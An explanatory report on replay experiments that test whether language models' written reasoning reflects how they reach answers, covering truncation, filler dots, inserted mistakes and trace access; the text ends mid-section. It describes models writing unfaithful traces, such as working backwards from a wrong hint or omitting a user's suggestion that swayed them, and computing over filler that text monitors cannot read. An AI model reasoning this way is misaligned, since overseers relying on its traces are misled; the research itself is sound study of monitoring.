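# Replaying a language model's stated reasoning to test whether it reproduces the model's success

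## What it means to replay a model's stated reasoning

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. This reasoning is called the model's chain of thought, or trace, and the model that wrote it is the trace's author. Traces look like explanations, and people use them that way. A doctor might read one before trusting a suggested diagnosis, and a safety team might scan thousands for signs of misbehaviour. Both the doctor and the team assume that the trace contains the strategy the model used to reach its answer.

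Replay experiments test that assumption. The experimenter gives a model's reasoning trace, whole or altered, to a reader (the same model, another model or a person) and checks whether the reader reproduces the original model's answer or success. This requires only text, not access to the model's internals. The results are hard to interpret because a reader can get the right answer from a trace for reasons that have little to do with how the original model got it.

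Finding the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 illustrates most of the ideas. The number has 85 digits, so writing it out would be tedious. Suppose the model's stated reasoning is that the remainders of the powers of 7 repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1, and that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. The pattern repeats because 7 itself leaves 2, so each further factor of 7 doubles the remainder, less any whole fives: 2, then 4, then 8 (which leaves 3), then 6 (which leaves 1), then 2 again. Every fourth power therefore leaves 1, including the hundredth.

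### From question to trace to answer

Reasoning models learn to write long traces during training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual method, using DeepSeek's R1 as their example. The model receives a problem and writes intermediate tokens, followed by a marked-off answer that a program checks. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make sequences with correct answers more likely and those with incorrect answers less likely. No step in this process checks the trace. DeepSeek did add data and filtering to the released R1 to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese, but this made them easier to read, not necessarily more accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should stop calling these tokens reasoning. The training argument alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that meaningful traces aren't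 guaranteed, not how often models produce them anyway.

A reasoning trace affects the model's answer in the same way as any other text in its context. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the question and the tokens it has already generated. An experimenter can therefore stop the model after the question, insert different text in place of the trace, and let the model continue to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) based their experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* on this. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model multiple-choice questions, let it reason after the phrase "Let's think step by step", and then asked in a separate prompt for the single most likely answer. They could replace everything between the question and that last prompt.

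Four kinds of replay recur in the literature. Applied to the running example, they look like this:

- Truncating: "The remainders of the powers of 7 repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1." The text stops there.
- Corrupting: "The remainders of the powers of 7 repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1; 100 is two more than a multiple of 4." A reader that follows this should answer 4.
- Rewording: "Divide successive powers of 7 by 5 and you get 2, 4, 3, 1 over and over; 4 goes into 100 exactly, which gives 1."
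- Transplanting: the original text, unchanged, goes with the question to a different model or to a person.

The text left after truncation is a prefix, and what the reader may do next matters. A forced answer requires the reader to answer immediately from the supplied text, while a free continuation lets it reason further first. Given the prefix above, a reader under free continuation can write the missing sentence about 100 itself, and its success then depends partly on its own ability as well as on the prefix. Lanham and colleagues forced an answer after cutting a trace, but after inserting a mistake they let the model write the rest of the trace before answering.

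Edits also differ in how natural they are. An on-policy edit is one that the author could plausibly have written at that point. The slip about 100 probably qualifies, but a sentence about the weather would be off-policy. If a reader goes wrong after off-policy text, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the text's meaning or just its strangeness caused the error. Lanham and colleagues used a language model to write the mistakes for their edits, and judged that it produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

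Their traces were short, averaging four sentences, so changing one sentence in 2023 meant changing about a quarter of the argument. Traces have grown since. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared twelve models, whose average trace lengths ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens. Changing one sentence in the longest of these traces probably changes well under a hundredth of the argument, so similar edits at the two dates are not really the same experiment.

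### Three claims that people run together

People tend to draw one of three conclusions from a replay's success or failure. The first, dependence, is that a different trace would have led the author to a different answer. The second, sufficiency, is that the trace is enough for some other reader to reach the answer. The third, generality, is that the strategy in the trace works on new problems. The table gives three invented cases for the 7^100 question.

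| Case | Dependence | Sufficiency | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author has memorised the answer, but writes the full trace about repeating remainders | No | Yes | Yes |
| The trace is "7 has order 4 modulo 5, and 4 divides 100"; the author needs it, and a small model can make nothing of it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The trace is "Powers of 7 whose exponent ends in 0 leave 1", and the author applies that rule | Yes | Yes | No |

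The rule about exponents ending in 0 happens to work for 100 but fails for 10, since 7^10 leaves a remainder of 4. In every case two of the claims hold and the other fails, so no claim follows from the other two, even taken together.

Real models come close to some of these cases. The assistant model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% on a set of easy grade-school science questions both with and without a trace, and the trace changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, with the same prompting, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, so dependence on a trace is a property of the model and the task together. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. But a trace that didn't raise the model's own score on the science questions might still help a reader who cannot do grade-school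 science.

A strong model can also write traces that are of little use to other models. Roytburg and colleagues gave prefixes of traces from twelve models to two much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the twelve, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, yet its traces helped the most. Overall, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the help its traces gave was negative but modest, at −0.39. The experiment did not test whether gpt-oss-120b needed its own traces. It does show that whether a trace is sufficient has to be judged for a particular reader, because a trace that is enough for a strong model may be useless to a weak one.

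The training recipe gives some reason to expect lucky rules. It rewards the correct answer, so on any single problem, a rule that happens to work earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Replayable and faithful

A trace is replayable if a reader reaches the model's answer more often with it than without it. It is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition Lanham and colleagues take from earlier work. A reader's success cannot establish that a trace is faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the model that wrote the trace reached its answer.

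The clearest illustration comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59. One route in the computation estimated the size of the sum while a parallel route found its exact last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

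A person following that description would add six and nine to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add three, five and the carried 1 to get 9, for a sum of 95. They could add any other pair of numbers the same way. The description therefore passes the tests of sufficiency and generality, but it is still not what the model did. Anthropic plausibly suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such hints, so it develops its own methods.

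Anthropic says that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The evidence that these parallel routes ran is therefore stronger than the evidence that no carrying took place anywhere. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives the finding some support from outside the company. It reports that three other mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating those helices. This method differs from the one in Claude but is equally unlike carrying.

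A more awkward objection is that the description wasn't a trace. The model gave it after the answer, so the answer cannot have depended on it. Had the model written out the carrying first, the answer might well have depended on the written digits. Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish between the tokens a model emits on the way to a solution and the explanations it gives afterwards. But steps written before the answer can be unfaithful too. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, and gave it an incorrect hint. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote down intermediate steps that would lead to it. A reader who follows those steps should reach the hinted number, as Claude did. Such a trace would be replayable, although it is unfaithful and its answer is wrong.

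Showing that the answer depends on the trace doesn't establish that the trace is faithful, either. Lanham and colleagues list ways in which a trace could drive the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. The model might use the extra tokens for computation that the text leaves out, or the choice of words might encode information that no human would notice. Conversely, reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can still describe accurately how it got there. Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

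### How much of the success comes back

"More often than without it" leaves open how much more. One way to put a number on it is the share of the author's advantage that the reader recovers:

recovered share = (reader with trace − baseline) / (author − baseline)

Each term is an accuracy, and the baseline is the reader's accuracy without the author's trace. The formula is this report's own, and the numbers that follow are invented.

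The recovered share depends on the baseline, even when the traces and answers are the same. Suppose an author model solves 90% of a set of problems, and a smaller model solves 70% of them when given the author model's traces. If the baseline is the 20% that the smaller model solves without any reasoning, the recovered share is (70 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 71%. If the baseline is the 60% that it solves with its own reasoning, the share is (70 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 33%.

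The share depends on the baseline because it equals 1 − (author − reader with trace) / (author − baseline). The reader with the trace scores 20 points below the author whichever baseline is used, but a higher baseline shrinks the denominator, so the share falls. If the smaller model scored 75% with its own reasoning, the share would be −33%, because the author's traces would have lowered its score.

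Both baselines are valid. With the no-reasoning baseline, the trace gets credit for everything that reasoning of any sort would have brought, including what the reader could have worked out alone. The trace gets credit only for what the author's text adds to the reader's own reasoning when the own-reasoning baseline is used. A recovered share is therefore close to meaningless unless the baseline is stated.

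The recovered share also becomes useless when the author has hardly any advantage to recover. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the trace raised the model's accuracy on the easy science questions by 0.77 percentage points. If that model is also the reader, and its accuracy without reasoning is the baseline, a one-point error in measuring the reader's accuracy would move the recovered share by about 130 points. On the algebra problems, the trace raised accuracy by 15.32 points, so the same error would move the share by about 7 points.

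A high share can also come from answer leakage. The trace about 7^100 ends with the answer, so a reader can copy the 1 without following any of the steps. Besides accuracy, it is worth measuring consistency, which is how often different readers give the same answer, right or wrong, from the same trace. If five models read the corrupted trace and all answer 4, they have perfect consistency despite zero accuracy. They may well have followed the text more closely than a reader that ignored it and answered 1.

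### Which traces experimenters can get

To run a full set of replays, an experimenter must be able to read the trace and replace it with other text. Outsiders can do neither with several of the best-known commercial models.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the Claude models, lists no setting that lets a customer read the raw reasoning trace. The customer gets either an empty field or a summary written by a different model, together with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw tokens hidden and a summary available on request. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the change to summaries came with the Claude 4 models.

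A summary is a poor substitute for a trace in these experiments, because the replay would test the summariser's text instead of the original reasoning. A summary can omit details, as when "used the repeating pattern of remainders" leaves out the four numbers that a weak reader needs in the running example. The summariser might also add a step that was missing from the trace.

It is also hard to insert text into Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's interface ignores anything a developer writes into an omitted thinking block, and Claude models from version 4.6 on reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on the newest models, though for some of them it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. The interface now checks that the conversation leading up to a thinking block is the one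 that produced it, and by default returns an error if anything has changed. The check is meant to prevent illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission, because a user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning. It also restricts replay researchers, who might have wanted to vary the earlier conversation while keeping the reasoning the same.

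Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have none of these limits. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, write the raw trace to a channel named "analysis" and the answer to one named "final", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Whoever runs the model can change the trace before the model writes the answer. Roytburg and colleagues drew their 84,396 traces only from open models, leaving out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the interfaces to those models return only summaries.

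The problem has two partial solutions. Developers can study their own models, and nearly all of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments worked at Anthropic. Experimenters can also paste another model's trace into a question for a closed model, but the closed model then receives the text as part of a request and not as its own reasoning so far. Most published replays still use traces written by open-weight models, so applying their results to the traces of closed frontier models is an extrapolation.

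## Cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with filler

In the simplest replay, called early answering, the experimenter cuts a model's trace short, makes the same model answer immediately, and checks whether the answer matches the one it gave after the full trace. This tests whether the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. If a model already answers "1" to the 7^100 question before writing anything about remainders, it evidently didn't need to write about them.

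### Early answering

Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. Their model's traces were much shorter than today's, so their numbers show where the method came from and are a poor guide to current models. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and sample 100 traces for each question.
2. Cut each trace after every sentence, and also before the first one, which leaves an empty trace.
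3. Put each prefix in the place of the full trace and force an answer.
4. Record whether this answer matches the one the model gave after the full trace, right or wrong.

To get a single number for each task, they plotted the match rate against the share of the trace that the model had seen, and measured the area between this curve and the 100% line. This area over the curve is 0 if the model gives its final answer at every cut, and it grows the longer the model's answer keeps changing. Here is an invented example:

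| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The curve always ends at 100%, because the last point compares the full trace with itself. The trapezoid rule takes the average match rate within each quarter of the trace, which gives 45, 60, 80 and 95%. These average 70%, so the area under the curve is 0.70 and the area over it is 0.30. An answer forced at a random point in the trace would therefore differ from the final answer about 30% of the time.

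Very different curves can produce the same area. The model in the table settles on its answer gradually, but the area would also be 0.30 if the match rate stayed at 50% for the first 60% of the trace and then jumped to 100%.

Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each length of trace and then averaged, giving common lengths more weight. The results varied widely between tasks:

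| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a trace | Gain from the trace, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 4.38 |
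| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder grade-school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (easier grade-school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 0.77 |

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the area had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA the trace often changed the model's answer, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between the area and the accuracy gain is 0.72, but almost all of that comes from AQuA, and without it the correlation is about −0.10.

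The area correlates much more closely with the model's accuracy *without* a trace (−0.94, and about the same if AQuA is left out). Eight tasks aren't many, but this fits a suggestion by Lanham and colleagues that the model relied on its traces for tasks where it could do little without them. The correlation could also arise because an answer that is close to a guess is easy to change, perhaps by adding any text at all. On AQuA, for example, the model scored 28% without a trace, when guessing among five options would give 20%. A large area therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the argument in its trace.

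Answer leakage also makes the end of the curve hard to interpret. The model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of a trace, and on AQuA the match rate stayed low until the final two sentences. Early answering can't show whether the model finished its calculation there or copied the answer once the trace had stated it.

In the best-known result of the 2023 experiments, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family. To save computation, they used only the empty trace, comparing each model's answers with and without reasoning. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than models of any other size on six. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that these models weren't yet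 capable of using it.

They repeated the comparison on addition problems, where they could set the difficulty by choosing how many numbers to add. Larger models changed their answers less, and a model of any given size changed its answers less on easier sums. They concluded that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful only when the model is capable enough, but not too capable, for the task. That conclusion treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, which later work disputes.

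### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

Early answering misses a trace that only makes the model surer of an answer it would have given anyway. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a version that records how the cut changes the probability of the answer:

truncation score at step *i* = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*)

Suppose that, on the 7^100 question, a model gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.60 with no trace and 0.99 with the full trace. Early answering records a match, but the truncation score is ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.50, because the full trace made the answer 1.65 times as likely. The score is also small for near-ties. If an answer's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and it overtakes its only rival, early answering records a change, but the score is just 0.04.

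Swaroop and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, a small open model, had an average score of 3.95 on grade-school maths problems and 0.21 on yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. This means that cutting the trace made the answer, on average, about 52 times less likely on the maths problems and 1.2 times less likely on the yes-or-no questions. They had first trained the model on answers without reasoning, which may have reduced its need for a trace.

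The answer format partly explains the gap between these two scores. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is guessing gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so a trace that makes it certain of its answer scores only ln 2, or 0.69. In a maths problem, the model may start by giving the right number a probability of one in a thousand, and a trace that makes it certain of that number then scores 6.9. Truncation scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models on one task than for comparing tasks.

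In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace after every token and compare the answer's probability at each cut with its probability after the full trace. They compute each difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions, and average the results. The divergence is bounded, which stops a few tiny probabilities from dominating the average. A score of 0 means the trace made no difference.

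They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers. After training, the score was below 0.1 on 18 tasks and had fallen on 19. They then trained the same model to answer directly, without writing a trace. On the tasks where the traces had mattered little, the direct version did about as well or better. This is stronger evidence than truncation alone, because the model learned those tasks without writing a trace. But the scores rose reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so training doesn't always produce reasoning that matters little to the answer. Larger models may behave differently from this small one.

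*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answer's probability step by step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the end of the trace, often in a single step, and later steps didn't change it. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. A long trace can therefore have a small area over the curve even if its opening steps were indispensable, because everything the model writes after settling on an answer counts as unneeded.

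### Replacing the trace with dots

A trace might help a model because of its length rather than its words. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the intermediate results of earlier ones. A longer trace therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers. If the benefit comes from this extra computation, meaningless tokens should help as well.

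Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explains why traces help by replacing the trace with strings of dots, from none up to the length of the longest of the 100 traces for that question. They concluded that it doesn't, because the dots did not improve accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. They also noted that long rows of dots may have been unlike anything in the model's training, so the experiment shows that this model did not use the dots, but not whether other models could.

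Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use filler in place of written reasoning. They trained a tiny, 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 15, 42 and 53 qualify because 1 + 4 + 5 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. On lists of twelve short strings, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots before its answer. Without the dots it reached 66%, close to chance, despite five times as much training.

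On a second puzzle, which involved finding pairs, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written reasoning. Dots raised accuracy by 14.9 percentage points and written reasoning raised it by 16.4, so dots gave 91% of the benefit of written reasoning.

The result is limited because the model was hard to train to use dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot sequences with worked solutions that broke 3SUM into independent sums. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on slightly longer lists. The model also didn't learn to use dots from worked solutions in which later steps used earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning.

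The other limit is that an intermediate result can pass from one dot to a later one only by moving up through the model's layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A result written out as text, by contrast, goes back in at the bottom layer, and the model can start from there. Dots can therefore help with checking many pairs of numbers in parallel, but they can't replace a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. In complexity theory terms, a model with dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a highly parallel class.

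According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt found that filler tokens helped several newer commercial models that had no special training to use them. On questions that required chaining three facts, 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues had thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

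Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put filler between the question and the answer and showed the models five examples in the same format. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions asking for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, gained only a little on one task and nothing on addition.

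They could also read intermediate values, such as the two facts and then their sum, from the models' internal states at the filler positions. When they copied the internal state at those positions from one question to another, the first question's answer moved up the model's ranking of candidate outputs. On questions that asked for one fact plus a number, with 100 dots, that answer rose from about 96th place to 11th, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that the model was computing over the dots, and that the gain didn't just come from a change in formatting.

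The 2023 filler result is therefore out of date as a general claim about language models. The newer findings also make early answering results harder to interpret, because cutting a trace removes both its words and the extra computation they allowed. If accuracy falls, either loss could be the cause. One way to separate them would be to replace the cut sentences with an equal length of filler.

Gains from filler dots don't show that a model uses its ordinary written reasoning the same way. Brauer and colleagues chose short problems that the models could sometimes solve with no intermediate text. In DeepSeek V3, the computation over the dots looked like the model's usual single-pass computation spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value instead appeared in the computation just before the position where the model wrote it.

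### When the model could have managed without the trace

The main objection to early answering is that an unchanged answer may mean only that the model can solve the problem without its trace. A person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct derivation, and knowing the answer beforehand doesn't make the derivation deceptive. A model that can solve easy questions without a trace will look unfaithful on all of them, whether or not its traces are faithful.

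Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, made this case by repeating the model-size comparison on three families of open models. They began with a different flaw. Some small models favour a particular letter regardless of the question, so they give the same answer with and without a trace while understanding neither. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and divided one rate by another:

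normalised rate = (share of answers that stay the same with and without a trace) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling, without a trace)

A model that always picks A scores 100/100, or 1. Now take a model that knows nearly all the answers and keeps 95% of them when it reasons. With four options, shuffling leaves the correct answer on the same letter about a quarter of the time, so this model scores 95/25, or 3.8. After the correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful. The normalised rate was instead closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.)

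Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure must be flawed if better models automatically score as less faithful on it. If the measure were right, and capable models also wrote plausible explanations, those models would have to reason differently from people whenever they did a task well.

The 0.74 should be treated with caution, because the correction itself creates some of the relationship. As the example shows, knowing the answers lowers the denominator towards a quarter, which raises the score. Only models that reach the right answers because of their traces could combine high accuracy with a low score, and these benchmarks may have produced few such cases. Bentham and colleagues also retested only the comparison with an empty trace, not the full curve, but the −0.94 correlation in Lanham and colleagues' results suggests that the full curve has much the same problem.

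The size result held up only in part. Larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less, as in the original experiment. In another family, Pythia, the turning point came at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and the dip was much shallower after the correction. This suggests that no single size determines when a model stops needing its trace.

Correctness also confounds judgements of individual traces. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared a set of behavioural metrics with human judgements of which traces were unfaithful. They scored each metric by how often it would rank an unfaithful trace above a faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the traces judged unfaithful led to wrong answers. The metrics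 scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on traces with correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on traces with wrong answers, where most of the unfaithfulness was.

This is hard to reconcile with the model-size result. Early answering scores a model as less faithful on answers it can get right without its reasoning, whereas the human annotators found most of the unfaithfulness in wrong answers. The annotators could be mistaken too, but the two approaches clearly measure different things.

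### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked forced answers against the internal state of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's eventual answer using a forced answer, a probe and a monitor. The probe was a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The monitor was a separate language model that read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the text pointed to.

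On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions.

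Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces, both from the easier set, illustrate the difference. In the first, the model was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. According to the probe, it gave its final answer over 90% probability before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. In the second, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, and it first favoured the answer for Python 2. Partway through, it noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer. How hard the model finds a particular question seems to matter more than which benchmark the question came from.

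The probe helps with the disguised-accuracy objection because it shows that early forced answers on easy questions aren't just an artefact of the forcing prompt. Forced answers can even understate what is available internally. In smaller models, the probe came to outperform the forced answer as the trace went on, possibly because the sudden demand for an answer was off-policy. But the probe predicts which answer the model will give, not how the model arrived at it, so it can't show that the strategy written in the trace is wrong. The gap between the probe and the monitor also needs careful interpretation, because the monitor's instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. A large gap means that the text had not yet revealed the answer, and a sound derivation could produce the same gap until its last line.

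Forecasting is a middle case, because a model can't recall how a future event turned out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's immediate forced answer with the answer it gave most often when free to reason. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, 64% of a set from late 2025 and 56% of a set from the first quarter of 2026. For about two-thirds of questions, reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the candidate that was already leading. The paper concludes that the model has largely chosen its answer before reasoning begins. That fits most of the questions, but on the newest set the immediate answer differed from the reasoned one 44% of the time.

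## Inserting errors and removing steps

Unlike cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake changes the trace's content but lets the model continue it to roughly its usual length. If the answer depends on that content, a wrong step should often lead to a wrong answer.

Lanham and colleagues ran this added-mistake test on the same traces that they used for early answering:

1. Pick a sentence in the trace and have a language model write a mistaken version of it.
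2. Keep everything before that sentence, put the mistaken version in its place and delete the rest.
3. Let the original model write the rest of the trace from there.
4. Ask for the final answer and check whether it matches the original one.

In one example, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The question is what share of the whole population owns at least four, and the correct option is 7.2%. The inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model used the changed figure and calculated 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%.

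Lanham and colleagues note that the model often picks the closest option when its own result isn't listed. In this example, the option closest to 6% was 7.2%, the correct answer. Had the model picked it, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model's reasoning had followed the mistake to the end. Multiple-choice options can therefore hide some of the effect of a mistake.

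The area over the curve, here roughly the chance that a mistake at a random point changes the answer, was 0.52 for the algebra problems in AQuA and 0.07 for the science questions in ARC Easy. LogiQA scored 0.31, and the other five tasks scored between 0.11 and 0.23. Every task scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than it had on early answering. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the model samples new text after the mistake and could have reached a different answer without it. A good control is to have the model rewrite the rest of the trace from the original sentence. Without this control, it's hard to know how much of a score as low as 0.07 comes from the mistake.

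### Breaking the question into parts

The format of the reasoning also affects how much a mistake matters. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary traces with two kinds of decomposition, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in order in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, where it cannot see the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and compares the years.

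They used 300 questions from each of four tasks and inserted mistakes at three random places in each trace:

| | Ordinary trace | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Area over the curve when cutting the trace | 10.8% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

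Chain-of-thought decomposition tripled the sensitivity to mistakes but barely changed the sensitivity to cuts. The format probably explains part of this. A wrong year is used directly in the comparison, and a strict sequence of questions and answers gives the model little chance to correct itself.

The same format did worse on the last test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer and the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the measures and rate chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful than an ordinary trace, but that ranking depends on how they weight each measure. A model's answer can be highly sensitive to mistakes in its trace even when the trace omits something that influenced the answer.

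### When the answer stays the same

Suppose the trace for 7^100 contains the error "100 is two more than a multiple of 4", and the model still answers 1. It may have ignored the sentence, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. In the first case the answer didn't depend on that step, while in the second the model used the trace closely enough to check it. Lanham and colleagues' score counts both cases as signs that the model settled on its conclusion before writing its reasoning.

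*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies what a model writes after an error is inserted into its reasoning. In its example, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, but the edited reasoning says she buys 7, for a total of 12. The model has bypassed the error if it goes on to write that she has 8 apples, corrected it if it points out that the problem gives 3 and not 7, and propagated it if it writes that she has 12.

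Bypassing is still ambiguous, because a model can repair an error without writing anything about it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls a recovery faithful if the model's text identifies the error and unfaithful otherwise. The paper also reports a manual check that each error would have changed the answer if the model had carried it through. This check is necessary because some errors don't affect the answer. For example, changing the remainders "2, 4, 3, 1" to "2, 4, 2, 1" still gives 1 for 7^100, since only the fourth number matters.

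To tell ignoring from repair, an experiment therefore has to record:

- the answer that the mistake would produce if the model carried it through
- whether the text after the edit bypasses, corrects or propagates the mistake
- the conclusion reached inside the trace, separately from the final answer
- how often the answer changes when the model rewrites the trace from the unedited sentence
- how often the model gets the right answer with no trace at all.

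If the model reads the slip about 100 and gives the predicted wrong answer, 4, it has very probably followed the slip. If it answers 2, the edit may only have confused it.

### How recent reasoning models respond to edits

Models that learned to write long traces usually recover from a single mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine open-weight models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Their edits included a wrong reasoning step and an invented mathematical fact. The model that wrote the trace then continued the edited version eight times, and they counted a problem as a success if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

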